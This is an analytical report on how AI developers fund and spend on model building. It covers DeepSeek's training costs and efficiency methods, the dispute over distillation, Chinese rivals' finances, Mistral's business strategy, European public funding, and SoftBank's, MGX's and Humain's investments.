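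DeepSeek doubled its target for the second round partly because Nvidia's chips had become more expensive in China. 钛媒体 reports that the price of a server with eight B300 chips, which Nvidia cannot freely sell there, rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan ($2.8 million), more than five times the price in most countries. If DeepSeek spent the whole second round on these servers, it would get about 44,000 chips, which a developer in most other countries could buy for around $3 billion. Liang was right in 2024 that chips were the limit, but by 2026 the shortage had also increased the amount of money DeepSeek needed.

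### What the $5.6 million figure covers

DeepSeek's reputation for thrift comes mostly from one cost estimate in its technical report on V3, a model it released in December 2024. DeepSeek calculated the estimate by multiplying the hours its chips spent on training by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
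| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final training to follow instructions | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Training V3, the model that DeepSeek turned into R1, would have taken about 57 days on the 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips the company used. When R1 made DeepSeek famous a month after V3's release, V3's reported training cost helped to wipe nearly $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in a day. People often give V3's cost as R1's, as *China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI* does (Ngai and Leung, 2026).

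The figure is believable for what it covers, and the report says plainly that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out:

- salaries, which Fortune says are on the scale of ByteDance's
- the cost of collecting and preparing training data
- the purchase of the chips, which at roughly $30,000 each would be about $61 million for the 2,048 that trained V3.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had servers worth about $1.6 billion, which would cost another $944 million to run. Those figures cover all their equipment, which they used for many projects and for the fund's trading, so the cost of one model would be far lower.

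DeepSeek's 2025 results give a better idea of its costs. It lost 935 million yuan on about 47 million yuan of revenue, which implies costs of around $140 million for a year in which it improved V3 several times and ran a popular chatbot. Developing V3 from the first experiment to the finished model probably cost less than that, though many times more than $5.6 million. The true figure could be higher if High-Flyer let DeepSeek use its chips below cost.

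### What DeepSeek spends on later models

Turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate, according to DeepSeek's September 2025 paper in *Nature*. This figure also leaves out salaries and most failed attempts. For V4, the family of models DeepSeek sold in 2026, the company's total spending is more informative than the cost of a single training run.

In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan ($71 million) and a net loss of 715 million yuan ($107 million), so its costs were about 1.2 billion yuan. But it spent 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure over the same period, so most of that spending must be for equipment that it will depreciate over later years. DeepSeek's infrastructure spending was 23 times its revenue. By that measure it is much less frugal than Amazon's cloud business, whose capex was 1.11 times revenue.

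DeepSeek still spends much less than its American rivals. Its $1.6 billion paid for all its infrastructure for seven months, while Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in six months on research computing alone. DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), so its spending will probably keep rising.

The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reports that DeepSeek's annualised revenue more than doubled within a few months, helped by a price increase. In August DeepSeek raised the price of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) written by its best model, V4-Pro, from $0.87 to $1.98, or $3.96 at busy times. The same amount of output from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cost $25, according to 张.

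Liang told investors that he sets prices so that servers pay for themselves in ten months. Alibaba's Wu expects this to take up to three years. At Liang's rate, 10 million yuan of servers would bring in 1 million yuan a month and 60 million over five years, six times their cost. But his rule applies only to servers busy answering customers' questions, and DeepSeek uses most of its resources for research.

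Liang also said that annualised revenue of $1 billion would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, according to the transcript in 虎嗅's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026). DeepSeek reached that revenue about four months later, but by then its infrastructure spending was running at $2.8 billion a year. It could break even if it stopped expanding. Liang described this as his fallback and told investors that if AI progress stalled, selling access to the models would be enough to support a listed company.

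### How efficiency replaces spending

DeepSeek's engineers get more out of each chip in three main ways.

The first is to use only part of the model for each token. V3's 671 billion parameters are divided into many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token, so only 37 billion parameters are used at a time. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter per token, so training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Meta's Llama 3.1 used all of its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, more than 11 times as many. Meta reported 30.8 million chip-hours for that model, 11 times DeepSeek's total. V3 beat Llama 3.1 on most of the tests DeepSeek published.

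DeepSeek also reduced the computing resources needed for attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with earlier ones. The model stores data about all the earlier tokens in memory, and DeepSeek compresses that data. In V2, the model before V3, this cut the memory needed by 93% compared with an older DeepSeek model, so one chip can serve many more users. According to ChinaTalk, this compression and the use of experts started a price war among Chinese developers. In September 2025 DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it introduced a method that uses only the most relevant earlier tokens.

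Finally, DeepSeek does much of its arithmetic with less precise numbers. Developers usually store each number in 16 bits during training, but V3 uses eight for most of its heavy calculations. This halves the memory those numbers need and lets the chip do about twice as many calculations per second. Rounding errors can add up and spoil the training, so DeepSeek keeps the most sensitive steps at higher precision.

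Other Chinese start-ups also build models that activate only a small share of their parameters. *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission (Luong, 2026), reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 activates 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters and that a MiniMax model activates 10 billion of 230 billion.

Efficiency can substitute for spending only until richer competitors copy it. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and Luong notes that mixture-of-experts designs are now standard in leading models. Suppose an American developer has ten times as many chips as DeepSeek, and DeepSeek finds a way to get ten times as much from each chip. The two are level until the American developer adopts the same method, which puts DeepSeek behind by a factor of ten again.

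Liang seems to accept this. In May he said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what the leading American developers had, and that computing power was the main difference between them. More than a year earlier, SemiAnalysis had estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000, but many of those were H20s, which do only about 15% as many calculations as an H100, so the two figures may not conflict. Huawei had also allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its new Ascend chips. ChinaTalk quotes Liang as saying that DeepSeek needs these less than its larger Chinese competitors do because it can get "some noncompliant chips".

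### The dispute over training on American models' answers

American developers say that Chinese start-ups also save money by copying stronger models through distillation. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which can replace a lot of expensive work by human experts. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

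OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's researchers had already denied part of the charge when answering questions from *Nature*'s reviewers, saying that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They said V3 had trained on ordinary web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models, so it might have picked up some of their abilities indirectly. DeepSeek's defenders can also point out that the savings from its mixture-of-experts design, attention method and low-precision arithmetic come from its own engineering, which nobody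 can extract from a chatbot's answers.

As few as 150,000 good answers from a stronger model could be valuable, even though they would be a tiny share of a model's training data. At 5,000 tokens each, 150,000 exchanges would total 750 million tokens, about 0.005% of V3's training data. But the final stages of training need far fewer examples, and one important stage of R1's training used about 800,000.

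More recent evidence suggests that at least one company benefited from distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking it, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that this is partly why Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The claim comes from one anonymous source, but it is stronger evidence than a competitor's accusation, because a company that gained little from distillation would not have to delay a model when it lost access.

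DeepSeek may depend less on copying answers from models such as Claude. Liang said in May that half of its core researchers were labelling data. When an investor asked about the final stages of training, he said that DeepSeek trailed American developers there mainly in good labelled data. A company short of such data has a strong motive to copy answers, but if DeepSeek could easily get all the answers it needed from Claude, its best people would be unlikely to spend so much time writing them.

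American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Meta trained its Muse Spark model partly with Alibaba's Qwen, and that the American coding company Cursor built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Chinese companies had released those models for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had not given permission for the borrowing from theirs.

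### Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax

All three companies say they are working towards AGI, but they have had less freedom than DeepSeek to put off earning money.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, spun off from Tsinghua University in Beijing and sells models mainly to businesses. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes a video generator and an app for chatting with fictional characters, both kinds of product that Liang avoids. Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff at the end of 2025 that he wanted Moonshot to overtake companies such as Anthropic and become the world's leading AGI company.

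Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu raised about $560 million and MiniMax $619 million, together about a twentieth of what DeepSeek raised later that year. Moonshot is still private. Gordon reports that investors valued it at $18 billion in the spring. The table leaves Moonshot out because it doesn't publish accounts.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Net loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
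|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | January to July 2026 | $71 million | $107 million | $1.50 |
| Zhipu | 2025 | $105 million | $680 million | $6.50 |
| MiniMax | 2025 | $79 million | $250 million, adjusted | $3.20 |

The figures cover different periods, which makes DeepSeek look better by comparison. In 2025 DeepSeek lost about $20 for each dollar of revenue, the worst ratio of the three, though OpenAI's operating loss that year was more than 150 times as large as DeepSeek's net loss. MiniMax has also grown quickly since then. In August 2026 it announced that its annualised revenue had risen by 500%, according to 钛媒体's *烧钱与营收并进，DeepSeek被曝前七个月收入4.75亿元*.

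Because their revenues are small, these companies depend on investor sentiment. By April, Zhipu's shares had risen more than 570% from their listing price and MiniMax's more than 470%. Both companies' market values then fell sharply after early investors became free to sell in the summer. 钛媒体 links these falls to DeepSeek's decision to keep a larger reserve in case the AI boom ends.

### How far behind the frontier they are

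Chinese models have stayed closer to the frontier than one would expect from their developers' budgets. OpenAI spent more than 100 times as much as DeepSeek in 2025. Yet Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months, at most two months more than that average.

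Matching last year's best models costs less than developing them first, because a follower knows which ideas have worked and can skip many failed experiments. It may also be able to train on answers from the leader's models. These advantages are much less useful for getting ahead, which is what Liang and Yang want. The comparison also covers only released models, so it understates the gap if American developers have better ones that they have not released.

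Moonshot could fall further behind because of the November 2026 chip rule. It usually releases a major model every six months, but The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each new Kimi model is six months behind the frontier at launch, a release every six months keeps Moonshot's best model between six and 12 months behind, or nine on average. With the same lag at launch, yearly releases would leave it between six and 18 months behind, or 12 on average.

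Zhipu, which was already on a US trade blacklist, had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026. The same report says the chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu has released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says matches models with two to three trillion.

A model that is nine months behind and costs a sixth as much can be a good purchase for customers, but the delay may matter more to a company trying to build AGI. Liang told investors that AGI will arrive gradually, with no single critical point, which suggests that a follower can still reach it. But he also expects progress to speed up as AI helps with AI research. If he is right, the developers with the best models and the most chips will benefit first, and a nine-month gap will mean a larger difference in ability every year.

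## Mistral: a European developer that puts business customers first

Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, isn't trying to build AGI, so being nine months behind matters less to it. It sells AI that banks, manufacturers and governments can run and control themselves. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded the company in Paris in April 2023. A year later Mensch, its chief executive, told the New York Times that "the whole A.G.I. rhetoric is about creating God", and that as an atheist he didn't believe in AGI.

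### What Mistral sells

A bank can download and use one of Mistral's open-weight models for free, but it still has to adapt the model to its own documents, connect it to its software and keep it running. Mistral charges for help with all of this. Its product Forge trains custom models on a customer's data, and its engineers work alongside the customer's staff. The company also rents out computing power and sells access to models on its own servers. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* (2026) reports more than 125 large business customers, including Airbus, HSBC and the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for chip factories.

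The licence for Mistral's flagship model, Large 4, protects this business. Companies can use and modify the model for free, but anyone who offers it as a service needs a commercial licence, as Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales*. A large cloud company therefore cannot rent out the model without paying Mistral.

Many customers run Mistral's models on their own infrastructure, according to 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026). Those customers buy the chips and pay for the electricity, much as iPhone owners do when Apple's models run on their phones, so Mistral can serve them with little capital spending of its own.

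In June 2026, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two models for nearly three weeks, which helped Mistral's sales pitch. A bank running a Mistral model on its own servers would not have been affected. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, quotes Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, as saying that "business continuity" is the top request from customers in regulated industries.

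This independence is only partial, because most of the chips come from the United States, as Gerut (2026) notes in *‘Getting control where we can’*. The US government could stop a European bank from buying more chips, but would find it much harder to switch off the ones the bank already had. Chinese open-weight models offer the same protection against a cut-off, so Mistral also has to persuade customers that a European model is safer. Stock argues that someone could alter a model to leak a company's secrets, and that China might restrict exports of its models.

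### Whether Mensch has changed his mind about AGI

Mensch objects to AGI talk partly because he thinks it exaggerates what AI will do. In June 2025 he said Amodei was overstating the threat when he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Mensch said he worried more about people losing skills by relying on AI. He also had a commercial reason to play down AGI, since Mistral could not outspend the companies racing to build it.

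He has since become more ambitious about models. In October 2026 he warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). In September, Mistral had described the contest to build the most powerful model as the central question of an earlier period. Seven weeks later, when it released Large 4's weights, it said it was committed to building "the world's most capable models".

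Mistral wants a frontier model, but that doesn't mean it wants AGI. Its September announcement doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and it describes frontier research as the foundation for the company's infrastructure and products. By contrast, Liang says DeepSeek's products are by-products of its research. Mistral still has a business-first strategy, but that strategy now requires much better models than Mensch once seemed to think.

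### What Mistral has raised and spent

| Date | Source of money | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 to June 2024 | Three early rounds | €1.1 billion | €5.8 billion |
| September 2025 | Round led by ASML, which put in €1.3 billion | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion |
| March 2026 | Bank loans for chips | about €0.7 billion ($830 million) | |
| September 2026 | Round led by Samsung | €3 billion | more than €21 billion |

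In February 2026 Mensch said that annualised revenue had passed $400 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. He expected it to exceed €1 billion by the end of the year and planned about €1 billion of capex for 2026. If he meets both targets, Mistral's capital intensity will be around 100% or higher, close to that of Amazon's cloud business. Mistral would be a heavy spender by that measure, but it is a private company, and outsiders cannot check its targets against audited accounts.

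Most of the money is going into data centres. The bank loans pay for 13,800 Nvidia chips at a site south of Paris, and in February Mistral announced a €1.2 billion investment in Sweden, where it expects to open a data centre in 2027. It wants 200 megawatts of capacity in Europe by the end of 2027. At Amodei's estimate of $50 billion a gigawatt, that would cost $10 billion, more than Mistral has raised in total. Mistral will probably have to borrow more or lease some of the capacity.

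Alphabet's capex averaged about $560 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. At $1.17 to the euro, Mistral's planned capex for the whole year equals about two days of that spending, and all the money in the table equals two weeks of it.

### What this budget buys

Large 4 has about a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips. That is about 5.8 million chip-hours, twice as many as DeepSeek needed for V3, and Mistral's chips were much faster.

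Mistral's bank loan works out to about $60,000 per chip. At that price, the chips that trained Large 4 would cost $240 million, which Alphabet spends in about ten hours. Like DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, this estimate excludes earlier experiments and the pay of about 300 researchers.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. The table gives its October scores. Large 4's score comes from Maier, who used a slightly later version of the index.

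| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 26 |

Mistral's Large 4 is well behind the leading models, and even behind Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's current models. Its preview version was the best model from outside the United States and China, according to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026). It had little competition, because few companies elsewhere train models of this size.

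Mistral's small budget explains much of its gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, but less of its gap with Chinese developers. Zhipu, whose resources were closer to Mistral's than to OpenAI's, still made a better model than Mistral by this measure. Zhipu may have saved money by training on American models' answers, but unlike Mistral, it could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips.

Large 4 does better at coding, which Mistral worked on for three more weeks between the preview and the release. It scored 48% on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, about the same as GLM-5.3, and used 47% fewer tokens per task. The extra training raised its score on one test in that index, Terminal-Bench 4.0, from 28% to 41%, one point above GLM-5.3. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67%, though Moonshot had not yet released its weights.

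Some of Mistral's claims go further than the evidence. Mistral says that Large 4 leads open-weight models on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, with 19.7% against 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But Artificial Analysis gives an October version of the DeepSeek model 28%. The results may come from different versions or test set-ups, but Mistral's lead disappears if customers use the newer version. Stock also called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. In Mistral's own chart of Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity index, it scores 51%, behind DeepSeek's model at 57% and one from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi at 56%.

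Large 4 costs $2.10 per million output tokens, less than a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 5. A bank that must keep its data on its own machines may not be able to use the closed models at the top of the table. For such customers, Mistral mainly has to beat other open-weight models, and a buyer who doesn't trust Chinese ones has few alternatives. Mistral's budget is enough to compete in that market, but probably not for customers who simply want the best model.

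### Why Mistral is so much smaller than its American rivals

Europe has less venture capital than the United States. Mistral's latest round was the largest equity round a European technology company had ever completed, but OpenAI's March 2026 round was about 35 times as large.

But Mistral has also raised money outside Europe, from investors including Samsung, Nvidia, BlackRock and several of Silicon Valley's best-known venture firms. Relative to revenue, they paid a similar price to OpenAI's investors. Mistral's valuation is about 21 times the annualised revenue that Mensch expected for the end of 2026, and OpenAI's latest valuation is about 25 times its annualised revenue in October. At 25 times revenue, Mistral would have raised about €3.6 billion instead of €3 billion by selling the same share of the company. By 2026, Mistral could not raise as much as OpenAI mainly because it had much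 less revenue. A shortage of capital may have mattered more in 2023 and 2024, when more money could have paid for better models and perhaps attracted more customers.

The lack of a European cloud giant is a better explanation. Amazon has helped Anthropic grow by providing money, chips and customers, and no European company could do as much for Mistral. OVHcloud, a leading French cloud company, had revenue of about €1.1 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, less than ASML alone invested in Mistral. Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral in 2024, but Mistral can hardly let an American company pay for most of its data centres when it sells independence from American suppliers.

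High energy prices matter much less. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that companies in the EU paid two to three times as much for electricity as those in the United States. Nolan reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster. If electricity cost 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour, running that cluster for a year would cost about $9 million more. Over five years, the extra cost would be less than a fifth of the price of the chips. A company might build in Sweden instead of Germany to avoid that cost, but it is too small to explain why Mistral spends only as much in a year as Alphabet spends in two days.

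Fragmented demand is harder to measure. European customers have different languages, regulators and purchasing rules, and Mistral trained Large 4 on every official EU language to reach more of them. Growing by sending engineers to each client is also slower than growing by selling chatbot subscriptions, because the company must hire before it can take on more projects. American developers face the same differences when they sell in Europe, but they can first grow large in a single home market.

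Mistral chose its customers, but its budget seems to be mostly what it could afford. Mensch's views on AGI make it plausible that the company chose to stay small, since a company that doesn't expect superintelligence has no reason to spend as Zuckerberg does to insure against arriving late. But *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, argues that Mistral started as a direct competitor to OpenAI, lost ground for lack of computing power and funding, and then repositioned itself as a seller of European sovereignty. Mistral's use of its new money supports this account. It built data centres and trained its largest model yet, and Franzen reports that Lample expects still larger ones.

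### Aleph Alpha's retreat

Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was once Germany's rival to OpenAI. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million of funding from a group including the engineering company Bosch and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Much of this was research funding and promised orders, so the company had far less than the announced total to spend freely on chips.

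Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg in September 2024 that "just having a European LLM is not sufficient as a business model". The company stopped competing to build large general models and focused on software that helps companies and public agencies use AI, including models from other developers. In April 2026 it agreed to merge with Cohere, a larger Canadian developer that also sells to businesses.

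Aleph Alpha and Mistral had similar customers and made similar promises about European control, but only Mistral kept training large models. It had more money and better-known models, and developers around the world were already using them. Aleph Alpha's experience suggests that customers who want independence won't pay enough for it if the model is too far behind. Even a business-first company therefore has a reason to spend heavily on research, which may be why Mensch now talks so much about the frontier.

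### How much European public money has arrived

In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, mostly from private investors. The plan included €20 billion for four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission expected it to take several years to mobilise the full €200 billion, which is only slightly more than Alphabet's planned capital expenditure for 2026.

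By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in building gigafactories in 16 countries. EU governments approved the necessary legal changes in January 2026. At that point, nearly a year after the announcement, the EU had not chosen a site or committed any of the €20 billion to one.

The EU's share would also be much smaller than the headline figure. Under the new rules, it can pay up to 17% of a gigafactory's capital cost, and the countries involved must at least match its contribution. On €20 billion of construction, the EU would pay at most €3.4 billion. Private investors would have to provide most of the rest, and they will want to know who will rent the chips.

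Smaller amounts of public money have arrived faster. By October 2025 the EU had selected 19 "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers, and the first seven had a combined budget of about €1.5 billion in EU and national money. Mistral has also received public money directly. The Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund, which also takes private money, co-led Mistral's September 2026 funding round, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. France's public investment bank and Luxembourg also took part. Mistral can spend the money from that round on chips without waiting for the EU to decide where to build a gigafactory.

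## SoftBank, MGX and Humain: Japanese and Gulf money behind AI

By October 2026 SoftBank, an investment company in Tokyo, had put $64.6 billion into OpenAI, more than eight times what Mistral had raised from all its investors and lenders. The state-backed companies MGX, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, are also investing heavily in AI. None of the three countries has a developer near the frontier. These investors leave most frontier research to American companies, even when their stated goal is superintelligence.

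### What Masayoshi Son wants

SoftBank's founder and chief executive, Masayoshi Son, once planned to hand over the business in his 60s. In *CEO Message*, Son (2026) announces at 68 that he will stay on into his 70s to work on "bringing ASI to life". He adds to the usual definition of superintelligence that it should be guided by wisdom and make people happier. Much of his definition, like Microsoft's definition of "humanist superintelligence", is about purpose, and whether a system meets it would be hard to test.

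SoftBank doesn't plan to build this superintelligence alone. Son wants the company to be the leading "platform provider", with strong positions in four areas. OpenAI supplies the models, and Arm, a British chip designer that SoftBank controls, supplies chip designs. SoftBank is also developing data centres with their own power plants, and has agreed to buy the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB for $5.4 billion.

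Son compares these areas to the four corners of an Othello board, which players keep for the rest of the game once they take them. But SoftBank's hold on OpenAI is weak, because it owns only about 13% of the company, and OpenAI can buy its chips from Nvidia and rent its data centres from Oracle.

Son also wants SoftBank's net asset value, the value of its holdings minus its net debt, to reach 1 quadrillion yen in 2042. It was 74 trillion yen ($458 billion) in June 2026, so it would have to grow by nearly 18% a year, compared with about 22% a year over the previous 16 years. SoftBank could reach this target without anyone building superintelligence, as long as its shares in AI companies kept rising in value. An investor who cared only about returns might therefore have made much the same investments.

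### What SoftBank sold and borrowed

SoftBank began investing in OpenAI in September 2024. Its largest single payment was $22.5 billion in December 2025, as it announced at the time. It then agreed to pay another $30 billion in three equal installments during 2026, as described in SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026).

To pay for this, Son sold some of SoftBank's best-known holdings. Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025) reports that SoftBank sold its whole stake in Nvidia for $5.83 billion in October 2025. AlphaSense's *SoftBank Group Corp. Earnings* puts sales of Nvidia, T-Mobile and Deutsche Telekom shares at $21.3 billion and borrowing against other holdings at $15.9 billion. SoftBank also raised the limit on a loan secured by its Arm shares to $20 billion, according to Munene's *SoftBank Returns to Profit in Q4 as OpenAI Valuation Boosts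 Investment Gains*.

In March 2026 SoftBank arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to be replaced with longer-term funding. It had drawn $30 billion by September, when it decided to repay the remaining $25.9 billion six months early, according to SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026). That month it also borrowed $11.9 billion for two years from about 20 banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). It also sold more than $11 billion of junk bonds, which pay high interest because the borrower has a weak credit rating. Wilkins (2026), in *SoftBank Loses $7 Billion*, calls this the largest corporate junk bond sale ever. The new borrowing gave SoftBank more time, but at high interest, up to 9.75% on the bonds.

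### A budget that depends on share prices

SoftBank Group decides what it can afford based on its loan-to-value ratio (net debt divided by the value of its holdings), according to its *Fiscal 2025 in review*. It has no fixed investment budget. It aims to keep the ratio below 25% in normal times and below 35% in an emergency, and it keeps enough cash to repay two years of bonds.

Suppose a holding company has $20 billion of net debt and follows the same rule. The last column shows how much more it could borrow to buy new holdings before reaching 25%.

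| Value of holdings | Loan-to-value | Room to borrow |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 13% | $23 billion |
| $100 billion | 20% | $7 billion |
| $80 billion | 25% | none |
| $57 billion | 35% | none, and at the emergency limit |

When its holdings rise from $100 billion to $150 billion, the company can borrow more than three times as much, although it has earned no extra cash. The rule protects lenders, but it lets the company buy most when AI shares are expensive and stops it from borrowing to buy when they are cheap.

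SoftBank went through something similar in 2026. Its loan-to-value ratio was 13% at the end of June, when AI shares were booming, and had risen to about 20% by the autumn, according to 虎嗅. At 13%, its holdings could have lost 48% of their value before the ratio reached 25%, but at 20%, a fall of only 20% would bring it to that level.

### SoftBank after the fall in AI shares

On 1 June 2026 SoftBank overtook Toyota as Japan's most valuable company, with a market value of 48.8 trillion yen. On 20 November its shares fell by 14.5%, leaving it worth about 17 trillion yen ($107 billion).

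SoftBank had already reported a loss of 1.1 trillion yen ($7.0 billion) for the September quarter, its first in nearly two years. More than half came from $3.7 billion of charges on power equipment for American data centres. Dow Jones' *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that SoftBank had reserved far more power plant turbines than it could use. The chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the company had rushed to secure equipment that was in short supply, and that this was not the time to invest aggressively. Son's goal had not changed, but SoftBank's lenders had become more nervous.

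In October, insuring $10 million of SoftBank's debt against default for a year cost about $432,000, the most for any major Japanese company. 虎嗅 quotes the analyst David Gibson, who says SoftBank used to bet on many numbers at roulette and now bets only on red or black. That is a little unfair, because SoftBank still owns most of Arm and controls a large Japanese phone company. But Arm's shares can fall along with OpenAI's value, because Arm also depends on demand for AI.

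Son admitted on 18 November that he had been wrong not to invest in Anthropic. He had met the company, but by then SoftBank had already chosen OpenAI and started investing in it. Anthropic listed its shares the next day at a higher valuation than OpenAI's. Unlike SoftBank, Amazon owns part of both companies.

### How a holding company's risk differs from a developer's

SoftBank's sales rose by 16% in the quarter it made its loss (Kageyama, 2026, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*). Sales are a poor measure of how its AI investments are doing, because they don't include OpenAI's revenue. SoftBank instead estimates the value of its OpenAI shares every quarter and records any change as a profit or loss. In the fiscal year to March 2026, OpenAI accounted for 6.7 trillion of SoftBank's 7.3 trillion yen of investment gains (Jiji Press, 2026, *SoftBank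 Group’s FY 2025 Net Profit Hits Japan Record*). If OpenAI's valuation changes by $100 billion, the value of SoftBank's 13% stake changes by $13 billion, almost twice the loss it reported for the September quarter.

SoftBank can turn these gains into cash for interest payments only by selling its OpenAI shares or borrowing against them, whereas Anthropic can cover its bills with customers' payments. The delay to OpenAI's listing makes both selling and borrowing harder. JCR's *SoftBank Group Announces Follow-on Investment in OpenAI* (2026), an opinion from a Japanese rating agency, warned in March that SoftBank's growing share of unlisted AI companies would make its net asset value more volatile.

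In other ways SoftBank is safer than OpenAI. It doesn't have to pay for the computing power OpenAI has ordered, so the most it can lose on its shares is the $64.6 billion it paid for them. SoftBank's 13% stake is worth about $160 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. Ignoring interest and dilution from new shares, that valuation would have to fall below about $500 billion before SoftBank lost money on the whole investment. The greater danger is that SoftBank has to refinance its debts while AI shares are low. It could then be forced to sell at a bad price, even if OpenAI's business was doing well.

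SoftBank wants to limit its risk on data centres in the same way. It plans 10 gigawatts in Ohio and 5 in France, which would cost about $750 billion at Amodei's estimate of $50 billion a gigawatt. SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) puts its total assets in March 2026 at $380 billion, about half that cost. Most of the money would have to come from loans that lenders could recover only from the project itself. Lenders are unlikely to agree without reliable customers, so these plans are weak evidence of what SoftBank will build.

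### MGX and Humain

MGX is an investment company in Abu Dhabi, the richest of the UAE's seven emirates. The Abu Dhabi state investment fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded it in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs both MGX and G42.

Humain is younger than SoftBank and MGX and does more of the AI work itself. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it in May 2025 to run data centres, develop models and sell AI services. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns it, and the state oil company, Aramco, has planned to take a minority stake.

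| | Abu Dhabi | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes in American developers | MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Humain put $3 billion into xAI shortly before SpaceX bought it |
| Data centres for foreign customers | G42 plans a 5-gigawatt campus, with 1 gigawatt for OpenAI | Humain plans 6 gigawatts by 2034, including 500 megawatts for xAI |
| Models of their own | Falcon, from a government institute | ALLaM, an Arabic model from Humain |

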